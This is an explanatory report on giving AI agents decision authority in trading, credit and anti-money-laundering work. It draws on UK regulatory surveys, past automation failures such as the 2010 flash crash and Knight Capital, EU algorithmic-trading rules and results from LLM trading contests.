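# Should autonomous AI agents decide in trading, credit and anti-money-laundering?

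## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority over a financial decision?

Banks, investment funds and payment firms make enormous numbers of small decisions every day, such as which orders to send to the market, which applicants to lend to and which unusual payments to investigate. Computers have done part of this work for decades by following rules written by people. Firms are now adding AI agents. An AI agent is software built around a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human direction. Most firms let their agents gather information and recommend actions. They are much less sure about letting an agent place the trade, refuse the loan or close the money-laundering case on its own.

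Decision-making authority is the power to make a decision take effect without a person approving it first. It has little to do with skill, since a crude program can have a great deal of authority while a very capable agent has none if someone must approve everything it produces. A firm also keeps its legal responsibility when it gives an agent authority. Four UK regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), issued a joint statement on personal AI agents on 30 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), they hold that a firm deploying an agent owes the same duties however autonomous the agent is.

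### How an agent differs from an algorithm or a scorecard

A pension fund that wants to sell 100,000 shares without pushing the price down might use a conventional trading algorithm to split the order into 200 slices of 500 shares and send them out at intervals through the day. The algorithm sends each slice without human approval, but a person chose the share, the amount and the slicing rule, and anyone with the code and the day's prices can work out what it will do next.

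A credit scorecard is simpler still. It assigns points for facts about the applicant, such as income, years at the same address and missed payments. It then compares the total with a cut-off that the lender's managers chose. The same application gets the same answer until they change the points or the cut-off.

An agent starts from a goal instead of a rule. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) describes a system that interprets the goal, breaks it into tasks, calls on outside tools and data, keeps track of its progress between steps, and revises its plan as it goes. In practice, this is a loop in which the model produces a request, such as one for a customer's last twelve months of payments, and ordinary software runs it. The software feeds the result back into the model's input, and the model then produces the next request or a conclusion.

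Designers add memory to this loop so that the agent can work over weeks. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system called FinMem, which has one module for the agent's risk tolerance and trading style, one for memory and one for the decision. FinMem stores daily news in a shallow layer of long-term memory, quarterly reports in a middle layer and annual reports in a deep one. It retrieves from all three before each trade.

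The same survey distinguishes three kinds of system in trading. An algorithm executes a strategy that someone set beforehand. A generative model, given a prompt, might forecast a price or write a report. An agentic system would watch the market continuously, adjust its strategy as conditions change, coordinate with other agents and run its own risk controls, while human managers set only the overall objectives. This describes what such a system could do, but the adoption figures suggest that very few firms run anything like it.

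With a credit scorecard, managers set the rule for every applicant in advance and the machine applies it. An agent decides part of the rule while it works on the case, such as which documents to open, how much weight to give a gap in employment, and when to stop looking. A firm that gives an agent authority to act therefore hands over some of the judgement as well as the execution.

A bank may also hand over more authority than it meant to. Han points out that the order in which several agents act, and what each one sees, can change the financial outcome even when the underlying model stays the same. Han also notes that outside vendors update their models on their own schedules. The system a bank's committee approved in March may therefore have changed slightly by June.

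### Three decisions, from input to effect

**Placing a trade.** Suppose a fund tells an agent to keep a portfolio of European shares within certain risk limits. The agent pulls prices, company filings and news through its tools, compares them with the fund's current holdings, and writes an order specifying which share to buy or sell, how many, and the worst acceptable price. Conventional software checks the order against hard limits, such as a maximum value. The order then goes to a broker or an exchange, and once another trader takes the other side, the fund has a new position.

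An AI agent has authority over a trade when it can send the order itself. If a trader has to press the button, the agent only proposes the trade and the trader decides. A limit check doesn't change who decides; it only caps how bad the agent's decision can be.

An agent deciding a loan application reads the form, the credit-bureau file and documents such as payslips and bank statements. It follows up discrepancies, such as a stated salary that the bank statements don't support, and may run the lender's existing scorecard. It then compares the results with lending policy and approves the loan, refuses it, or approves it at a particular interest rate.

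A credit decision takes effect when the lender sends the offer or refusal, so authority lies with whoever can release that message. A lender can split that authority, for example by letting the agent release approvals up to £5,000 but requiring an underwriter to release every refusal.

**Closing or escalating an alert.** Financial firms use anti-money-laundering (AML) checks to look for and report criminal funds. When a monitoring system raises an alert on a transaction or customer, someone must find out whether there is an innocent explanation. An agent doing this job retrieves the customer's history, looks up the people and companies on the other side of the payments, searches sanctions lists and news, and writes up the findings.

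The alert is then either closed or escalated. Closing it means treating it as a false positive, an innocent case that the system flagged. Escalating it means passing it to an investigator, who may file a suspicious activity report, which a firm must send to the authorities when it suspects criminal funds. In AML, letting an agent close alerts gives it much more authority than letting it escalate them, because an investigator takes over each escalated case but ordinarily nobody reopens a closed one.

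### Four levels of authority

Han sorts the uses of agents into four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. The levels apply to the three domains as follows, with Han's entries slightly expanded.

| Domain | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit orders that a person has approved | Execute trades and adapt |
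| Credit | Retrieve credit data | Recommend terms | Issue terms that a person has approved | Approve, deny or price loans |
| AML | Retrieve evidence | Recommend closing or escalating | Close or escalate once a person approves | Monitor and act |

The agent has decision-making authority, strictly speaking, only in the last column. In the other columns a human is in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. In the last column there may still be a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene but does not approve each action.

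A person makes the decision both when an agent recommends a trade and when it acts with approval, but the order is placed differently. A trader enters a recommended order by hand, whereas an agent that acts with approval has its own connection to the order system. The approval step is then the main safeguard against a bad output becoming a real trade, and a fault in it can let the agent trade without a person's approval, which nobody meant to allow.

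Firms can usually choose a middle course between approving every decision an agent makes and approving none. Under bounded autonomy, an agent acts by itself only within set limits, such as a maximum amount (the £5,000 loan limit, for example) or a list of permitted actions. Much of the practical argument is about how wide those limits should be. Two firms can both call their agents autonomous even if one agent is allowed to reorder a queue of alerts and the other is allowed to close them.

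*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes another ladder, which ranks systems by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It is a useful check on Han's, because someone listed as an approver on the process chart is in practice an observer if they have four hundred cases to clear in a morning.

Han ranks agents by authority because the more authority an agent has, the more evidence a firm needs to justify its decisions. If a model summarises a loan applicant's file and an underwriter refuses the loan, the underwriter can explain the refusal if the applicant complains. If the same model refuses the loan itself, the bank can only explain the refusal from whatever records it kept of the agent's inputs, steps and rules. Han uses the term "verifiability gap" for the shortfall between the evidence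 needed to justify a past decision and the evidence the firm has kept, and has run experiments on how it arises. A bank can be unable to account for a particular refusal even when its model is accurate and fair on average.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

The level of authority determines who decides. How much that matters depends on the decision, mainly on how large the loss from an error could be, whether anyone can reverse it, and who bears it.

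A bad trade can cost a great deal, but the firm can cap the order beforehand. It usually cannot cancel a completed trade, though it can make the opposite trade at whatever the price is by then. The firm or its investors bear the loss, which shows up quickly in the accounts, so someone has a reason and a chance to notice it.

When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses little, only the profit on that loan, but the applicant may lose a house purchase or a business. An appeal can reverse the refusal, though perhaps not before the seller has found another buyer. The bank also learns little from its own figures, because it can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

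A wrongly closed alert, a false negative in which the firm missed a guilty case, is the hardest of the three errors to put right because usually nobody knows it happened. The immediate harm falls on the victims of the crime that produced the money, and the bank may face a penalty years later if the case comes to light. Legal 500 reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, put the cost of financial crime to the UK at roughly £15 billion a year. By contrast, a wrongly escalated alert mostly wastes an investigator's time.

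It makes more sense to judge the stakes of an agent's decisions by everything it may do before somebody checks it than by a single case. Closing one alert for a £300 transfer is not a high-stakes decision, but an agent that closes ten thousand of them with the same blind spot has in effect adopted a policy, and a launderer who finds the blind spot can use it repeatedly.

### How much authority agents hold now

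The most useful evidence comes from the UK, because the regulators there asked about deployment and autonomy separately. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is the fourth survey of AI and machine learning in the sector by the Bank and the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions on agents.

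Among those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT gives the breakdown by autonomy:

- 80% used agents for decision support.
- 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, where certain actions need a person's approval.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement.

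The shares add up to far more than 100%, so firms evidently reported more than one kind. In Han's terms, decision support covers the first two levels, and execution within predefined rules is a form of bounded autonomy.

The 2% figure, which amounts to about two firms, has attracted most of the attention. It is easy to misread as the share of firms whose agents ever act alone, but nearly half of the respondents let agents carry out at least some actions under rules. Those firms have already given their agents a little authority.

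The actions seem mostly harmless. The most widely deployed agents help with office productivity and coding. About 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for each of executing trades, initiating payments and approving customer outcomes. That is at most about nine firms for each activity. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by another law firm, Lewis Silkin, interprets the survey as showing that firms will accept agents in internal work and customer communications but remain reluctant to let them make high-impact decisions.

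A loan decision presumably counts as a customer outcome. Closing an AML alert does not clearly fall under any of those three activities, so the survey is weaker evidence about AML than about trading or credit.

The survey results also need care because the firms described themselves, and a firm has some interest in appearing modern and prudent to its regulator. Legal 500 notes that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector, and that changes in the respondents and questions make comparison with 2024 difficult. A percentage of firms also gives a small broker the same weight as a large bank. Lewis Silkin reports that the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. If one of those ten handed loan decisions to an agent, it would affect many customers but change the headline percentage by only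 about one point.

The 2026 figure of 2% matches one from 2024, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that the regulators found in 2024 that 2% of AI use cases involved fully autonomous decision-making and 55% involved some automated decision-making. Those were shares of use cases across all kinds of AI, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only agents.

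The largest trading houses appear to take the same position as the survey's respondents. The Financial Times reported on their policies on 13 November 2026. According to the account in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. Such a policy covers the choice of what to buy or sell, so it would still allow the older order-slicing software, which sends orders without individual approval but doesn't choose the investment.

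These firms do use agents. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, from 28 October 2026, reports that some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that can do independent research. Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams, which pick investments by studying companies, to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but it does not want AI to come up with the investment case independently. This limits AI to "assist" and perhaps "recommend", even though Citadel would have a strong financial incentive to give it more authority if it thought that would be profitable.

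### Why other surveys seem to show more autonomy

The numbers from two other 2026 surveys are compatible with the UK ones once we look at what each survey asked, although they can give the impression that finance has already given AI agents authority over its decisions.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those had given them "some level of autonomy". The figures come from a survey of 340 IT and security professionals worldwide, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran between 15 January and 1 March. The Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) names the survey's sponsor as Anjuna, which sells tools for securing and governing autonomous software. Anjuna therefore has an interest in the finding that autonomy is increasing faster than control, though this doesn't make the finding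 wrong.

The larger issue is that "some level" is loose enough to include an agent that resets a customer's password, and customer service was the most common use, at 63%. About 58% of all firms (62% × 93%) have agents with some autonomy. In the UK survey, the share of firms in at least one of the three categories above decision support must be between 46% (if the smaller groups sit entirely inside the largest) and 70% (if no firm appears twice). The 58% falls inside that range, so the two surveys may be describing much the same situation, and the contrast between 93% and 2% comes from comparing the loosest definition of autonomy with the strictest.

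The other figure in circulation, 52%, is the share of industry respondents adopting agentic AI in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It combines the 29% of respondents running pilots with the 23% at a more mature stage. The question concerned the stage of adoption, so a firm whose agent drafts memos for a credit committee and a firm whose agent grants the loans could both answer "scaling".

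The 52% figure sounds like a measure of autonomy mainly because of how people describe the technology. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, for instance, describes agentic AI as able to make decisions and operate autonomously, then says 52% of finance firms already use it. A hurried reader will conclude that half the industry lets machines decide.

The Cambridge sample leans towards young technology companies, with 203 fintechs against 149 traditional institutions. The fintechs were further ahead, at 57%, but the skew matters less than one might expect because even the traditional firms were at 45%. It may matter more for mature deployments. In a global survey, about 21% of firms had moved past the pilot stage, and Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* judged that these were probably mostly fintechs using specialised products for well-defined,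 repeatable tasks, with regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in. Such products also have autonomy only within fairly tight bounds.

Regulators expect the bounds on agents' authority to widen. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, from July 2026, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems with the power to take them. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference on 30 June that a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", CNA reported. In the speech, *Agents of change*, she also spoke of a financial system in which agents devise and execute trading strategies. She said trading firms now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. When asked about the coming year, firms reported much more modest plans.

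## What are the arguments for delegating, and does existing automation support them?

People who want AI agents to have more authority usually argue that agents are faster, cheaper or more consistent, that they widen access to financial services, or that firms need them to keep up with criminals and competitors. Many add that delegating such decisions is not new, because machines have traded and approved loans on their own for decades.

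The case for delegation depends on whether a firm gains more by removing the person who approves an agent's recommendations than it loses through the errors that person would have caught. AI's usefulness alone doesn't justify delegation, because an agent that only recommends can already read a long loan file in a minute or so.

### Speed

Some financial decisions are only useful if made within seconds, and no person can review a case that quickly. For these decisions, a firm must either let a machine decide or act too late.

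Speed is one argument for delegating, and instant payments are the best example. ComplyAdvantage, which sells AML software, argues that these payments have cut the time available to assess an alert from days to seconds, according to FinTech Global's *Why agentic AI is the next frontier in AML*. In lending, Zhang and Garvey (2025) suggest in *From automation to autonomy* that agents could reassess borrowers continuously from live transactions, whereas a traditional credit score reflects a single point in time. They expect this to speed up approvals.

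The urgent step with a suspicious payment is to hold it. Software can do this within a second, and an investigator can decide later whether to release the money. A hold may badly inconvenience an innocent customer, but that is much easier to put right than the loss of money that has already left the country. Speed is therefore a good reason to let agents take protective steps that a person can reverse, but not to let them refuse mortgages, because those decisions don't need to be made in seconds. Language models are also far too slow for the fastest trading, which happens in fractions of a millisecond.

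### Cost and scale

Agents can handle a case for much less than a person can, and a firm can run as many of them as it needs. But if a person must approve every case, the number of staff still limits the number of cases. To get the full saving, a firm has to let agents complete cases without a person's approval.

Companies have measured smaller savings from AI than they planned. The consultancy Bain & Company surveyed 951 companies, and FinTech Global reports that 37% had aimed to cut costs by 11% to 20% with AI. Of those that measured the result, nearly 40% cut costs by 0% to 10%. These figures come third-hand, through a ComplyAdvantage post, cover AI in general, and don't match each company's target with its own result. ComplyAdvantage blames companies for spreading AI thinly instead of concentrating it on high-volume, low-value work. That may well be right, but ComplyAdvantage sells software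 for such work and so has an interest in this explanation.

A made-up example shows how much of the saving comes from letting the agent decide. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 cases a year and each takes an investigator 40 minutes. An agent that gathers the evidence and drafts a conclusion cuts the investigator's time to 10 minutes per case, which saves 50,000 hours a year, or about 30 full-time staff. Letting the agent decide saves at most another 17,000 hours, or about ten staff. The bank must subtract from that extra saving the cost of sampling the agent's decisions, monitoring it and repairing its mistakes. One serious failure could cost far more than the ten salaries saved.

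### Consistency

A fair institution treats similar cases the same way. Human professionals often don't, but a single model can apply the same standard to every case, so the model should decide.

There is strong evidence that people given the same case often reach different judgments. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a "noise audit" at an insurance company, in which underwriters independently priced realistic cases written by the company's executives. The researchers measured the difference between two underwriters' premiums for the same case as a percentage of their average. The executives expected a difference of around 10%, but the median was 55%, which is the difference between quotes of $9,500 and about $16,700. The median difference among the company's claims adjusters was 43%.

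These errors don't cancel out, because an insurer loses customers when it quotes too much and loses money when it quotes too little. The audit covered only one company, and setting a premium leaves more room for disagreement than approving or refusing a loan. Still, human judgement is hard to defend as the benchmark when a customer's premium depends so heavily on who handles the file.

Of these benefits, consistency also depends most on removing the person from the decision, because a reviewer who overrides some recommendations and accepts similar ones makes the decisions inconsistent again.

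However, a lender that wants consistency can get it from a scorecard. A language model may give different answers to the same file on different runs, or after a trivial change in wording. It may also be less accurate. *Evolution of Financial AI* (Asaad, 2026) points out that a gradient-boosted tree (a statistical model that combines many small decision rules) trained on past repayments may beat a language model at scoring loan applicants. Consistency also does harm when the standard is wrong. An applicant refused by one harsh underwriter can try another lender, but an applicant refused by a model won't gain much from doing so if the other lender uses the same model.

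### Access to services

Many people go without financial services because human help costs too much. Agents could make these services cheap enough for nearly everyone, but only if a professional doesn't have to approve every step. On this view, refusing to delegate protects people who already have advisers but harms those who don't.

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reports that regulated financial advice reaches only around 9% of adults. The government also warns that people already ask general-purpose chatbots about savings, mortgages and pensions, with no right to redress if the answer is bad. The realistic alternative to a bank's agent is therefore often an unregulated chatbot or nothing.

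This is a good argument for cheap, regulated AI advice, but someone with no adviser would get most of the benefit from a sound recommendation even if they had to act on it themselves. Letting an agent act helps mainly with tasks people put off. Zhang and Garvey give the example of an agent that notices spare savings, works out how best to pay down a credit card and makes the transfer. Even then, the customer may have to approve the transfer, depending on limits they have set.

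In lending, access improves only when an agent approves creditworthy people whom the old process turned down. Letting it refuse applicants does not improve access. Zhang and Garvey also warn that if the historical data reflect discrimination, agents could repeat it on a large scale.

### Criminals and competitors

One argument for delegating is that criminals now use AI to move money and evade detection, and rival firms use it to work faster. On this view, a bank that waits for human approval will fall behind both, so it has to delegate too.

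ComplyAdvantage links criminals' adoption of AI to a 900% rise in AI-enabled financial crime in recent years. That percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, and ComplyAdvantage sells tools to counter such crime. Criminals have surely become better equipped, but they can tolerate far more errors than a bank can. A fraudster can profit even if 99 out of 100 attempts fail, whereas a bank that wrongly froze the accounts of 99 out of 100 customers would soon lose them all. A bank can also match the criminals' tools without delegating the decision, by using AI to find suspicious payments and having people decide whether to clear them.

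The UK government calls scaling AI a strategic imperative for growth and competitiveness. Competitive pressure explains why firms might delegate before they are ready, but it doesn't make delegation safe. If every bank drops the same safeguard to keep up, none gains an advantage and their customers bear the extra risk. Most firms also don't act as if they must delegate soon, since very few in the Bank of England's survey planned to let agents execute trades within a year.

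### The argument from precedent

The argument from precedent is that regulators and the public have long accepted machines that trade and lend without a person approving each decision. AI agents are another such machine, so anyone who accepts the existing ones should accept agents under similar rules.

Regulators have accepted automated decisions, and markets have mostly coped with them. But failures have shaped the rules, and two of those rules show what kind of automated system regulators had in mind.

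#### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), explained the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The account below is from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Investors had been nervous about Greek debt all day, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Buy orders waiting in that market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

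- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund group started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its instruction was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
- **2:41 to 2:44 p.m.** High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, had bought some of these contracts and now sold about 2,000. As volume rose, the algorithm sold faster. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes.
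- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m.** High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 but adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%, and waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million.
- **2:45:28 p.m.** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price steadied when trading resumed.
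- **2:51 p.m.** The algorithm finished selling, by which time prices were rising rapidly.

The disruption had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, and some firms withdrew from the market altogether. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders completed over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. The Dow had fallen by nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348 points.

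The CME disputed how much the single sale mattered. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it noted that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and under 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running. But 9% was the algorithm's target, so its share would have stayed near that level however much damage it did. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton was probably closer to the truth when he wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

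The algorithm followed its instruction, but the instruction was flawed because it relied on heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. The same fund group had earlier made a sale of similar size using a mixture of manual orders and algorithms that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took over five hours then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The flash crash shows that a harmless-looking rule can turn out badly when other machines react to it, but it isn't simply evidence against agents, because an AI agent watching the price might have slowed down.

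#### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how its failure unfolded, starting with old code.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the function that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and nobody retested Power Peg. After that, it would send orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on again.

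In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers. The software reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth sent a stream of orders for shares that customers had already finished buying or selling.

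Senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million, and the SEC (2013) fined it another $12 million. Within a year, Knight's parent company had combined with GETCO, another trading firm.

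People were watching throughout and could intervene, but they didn't understand what they were seeing, and one of their attempted fixes made things worse.

### The rules for trading algorithms

The SEC punished Knight under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would breach preset credit or capital limits, that fall outside sensible ranges for price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker itself must control the financial limits, so a customer can't loosen them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

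Most of these duties had applied to Knight for about a year when its router failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met them, mainly by listing its existing controls and checking that those worked. The SEC found that the staff hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The European Union covers similar ground in Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, and in a set of detailed standards called RTS 6. A firm that trades by algorithm must:

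- test each algorithm away from the live market, then introduce it cautiously, for example with limits on the number of orders and the size of positions;
- block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume, and cap the number of messages its systems send to the exchange;
- monitor trading in real time;
- have a kill switch, a control that stops an automated system at once. Under RTS 6, it must be able to cancel all of the firm's outstanding orders.

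These rules already apply to AI agents. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), MiFID II covers trading in which a computer automatically determines individual order parameters, and ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, interprets this definition broadly. Software that only routes orders to an exchange is exempt, but an agent that chooses the share or the amount would clearly be covered.

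ESMA's non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading, published in February 2026, includes advice on AI. The law firm Macfarlanes notes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. A firm that buys an algorithm must be able to suspend trading without the provider's consent, as the law firm CMS explains in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

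### Where the precedent holds and where it fails

The precedent is strongest for limits that sit outside the system making the decision. Software can reject an order above €1 million whether a trader, an algorithm or an AI agent wrote it. The CME's five-second pause worked without anyone first diagnosing the cause of the crash. Controls like these let a firm limit an agent's losses even if it doesn't fully understand the agent, which supports delegation in trading.

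Experience with existing automation is much less helpful for judging whether the agent decides well. The fund's algorithm could vary only how quickly it sold, and Knight's router could choose only how to split orders and where to send them. Engineers can list and test most of what such systems might do. But an agent told to keep a fund's exposure to European banks modest has to work out what "modest" means, whether an insurer with a banking arm counts, and which reports to trust. A size limit will stop an order for a thousand times too many shares, but not an ordinary-sized order based on a misread company report.

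Fixed software is also easier to investigate after a failure. Engineers can run the same code on the same orders and see the same fault, so investigators could trace Knight's loss to a function that programmers had moved seven years earlier. A firm can repeat an agent's work only if it has kept the exact model, the instructions, and every document and search result the agent used. Even then the answer may differ, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. Asaad considers this loss of transparency one of the main obstacles to using agents for high-stakes financial decisions.

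Knight's own technician made the disastrous change, so a second technician could have caught it, but a bank has no such check on the updates that an outside vendor makes to its agent's model. Linklaters reports that ESMA is worried about a series of small changes adding up to a large one that nobody has tested. Testing before each major update only helps if the firm knows about the update. A bank can insist on a fixed version of the model, though the vendor will probably retire it eventually.

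Existing automation is a weaker precedent for delegating credit and anti-money-laundering decisions than for delegating trading decisions. Simple software can check an order's price and size, and whether it is a duplicate, without evaluating the decision to trade. No equivalent check exists for refusing a loan or closing an anti-money-laundering alert. For example, a lender could cap its agent at 50 refusals a day, but the cap would not identify which refusals were mistakes.

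Scorecards give lenders a precedent for delegating decisions, but only to a fixed rule. A lender can run a new scorecard on thousands of past applications before using it, see exactly whom it would have accepted and refused, and be confident that it will treat next month's applicants the same way. The lender can also test an agent on those applications, but the results give much weaker assurance if the agent may open different documents next month or run on a different version of the model.

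## Can AI agents trade well enough to be given money?

External limits can cap an agent's losses, but they don't make it good at trading. A fund that lets an agent place its own trades needs some reason to think the agent will trade at least as well as whatever it replaces.

Trading involves three jobs, and skill at one is little evidence of skill at the others. An agent that chooses investments has to predict prices better than other investors do, and it may take years to find out whether it can. An agent that executes an order someone has already decided on only has to get a good price, which a firm can measure on every order. An agent that manages cash has to keep enough money on hand for the day's payments without paying to hold more than it needs. Nearly all public tests concern the first job, the hardest of the three.

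### From prompt to order

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave agents their current holdings, recent prices and some news, and let them invest in 15 US stocks. Each agent wrote out its reasoning and then chose what percentage of the portfolio to hold in each stock and in cash. Ordinary software worked out the trades needed to reach those percentages.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes an agent that was told to speculate in a simulated stock market. A share cost $29 and paid an expected dividend of $1.40 per round, and the interest rate was 5%. The agent divided $1.40 by 0.05 to value the share at $28, predicted that the price would stay at $29, and offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50 or more. The valuation is correct and the reasoning is easy to follow, but if the agent's forecast was right, nobody would buy at $29.50 in the next round.

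The agent must also decide how much to risk. The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade real money, and Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* follows one trade from start to finish. On 19 October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259. Every two or three minutes, software sent it prices, volumes and technical indicators for six cryptocurrencies. The model concluded that bitcoin, at about $108,000, was breaking upwards out of a narrow range, and it produced an order with these terms:

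- Buy 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000, at 20 times leverage, which means putting up a twentieth of the value and in effect borrowing the rest.
- Sell if the price falls to $106,361, for a loss of about $1,000.
- Take the profit if the price reaches $111,000.
- Abandon the plan if a particular momentum indicator falls below 40.

The position was about six and a half times the size of the account, and the model's plan allowed for losing a tenth of the account on this trade. The model reviewed the position 443 times over almost 16 hours and held it each time. Bitcoin then reached $111,000 and the software sold automatically, for a gain of roughly $1,840 before fees.

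The model chose the size itself, based partly on its confidence, which it put at 0.72. Nof1 had told the models to tie position sizes to their confidence because early versions had made too many small trades. But Nof1 also found that the confidence scores helping to set those sizes seemed unrelated to performance. Alibaba's Qwen regularly reported the highest confidence and OpenAI's GPT-5 the lowest, whatever their results.

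### What happened when agents traded live

The first season of Alpha Arena began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures, with identical instructions and no news. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* gives the final results:

| Model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +$489 |
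| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

Together the models lost 28% of their $60,000, so Claude's successful bitcoin trade evidently wasn't typical of the contest. A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. If the contest had stopped then, both would have looked like exceptionally skilled traders.

Fees account for only part of the losses. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, less than a quarter of what it lost. It would have lost over $4,000 even without fees.

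A follow-up, season 1.5, moved to US technology stocks. Eight models competed in four contests over two weeks, each with $10,000 per contest. The instructions differed between contests; one set, for example, included information on how rivals were doing, and another called for high leverage. According to a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 results were profitable and the models lost about a third of the money overall. xAI's Grok 4.20 won, with an average gain of 12% and a profit in all four contests, according to the organiser's account in ForkLog. The contests seem to have covered the same fortnight, so a model whose positions happened to suit the market in those two weeks could have won all four for that one reason. Nof1 was still preparing season 2 in May 2026.

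The agents in LiveTradeBench did better, at least in stocks. Yu and colleagues ran 21 models for 50 trading days from August to October 2025, and every model gained between 1.8% and 6.3%. Since all of them profited, the most likely explanation is a rising market. The same models also traded on Polymarket, a site where people bet on the outcome of events, and 17 of them lost money. GPT-4.1 had the best result in stocks but lost a third of its money on Polymarket.

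To test whether the agents were merely guessing, Yu and colleagues replaced each day's portfolio with one the agent had chosen some days earlier. If an agent responds usefully to news, its older decisions should earn less. Long delays did reduce returns, and the researchers concluded that the agents weren't acting at random. In the stock market, though, a two-day delay slightly improved the results, so the agents gained little from their responses to the latest news about companies like Apple or Nvidia.

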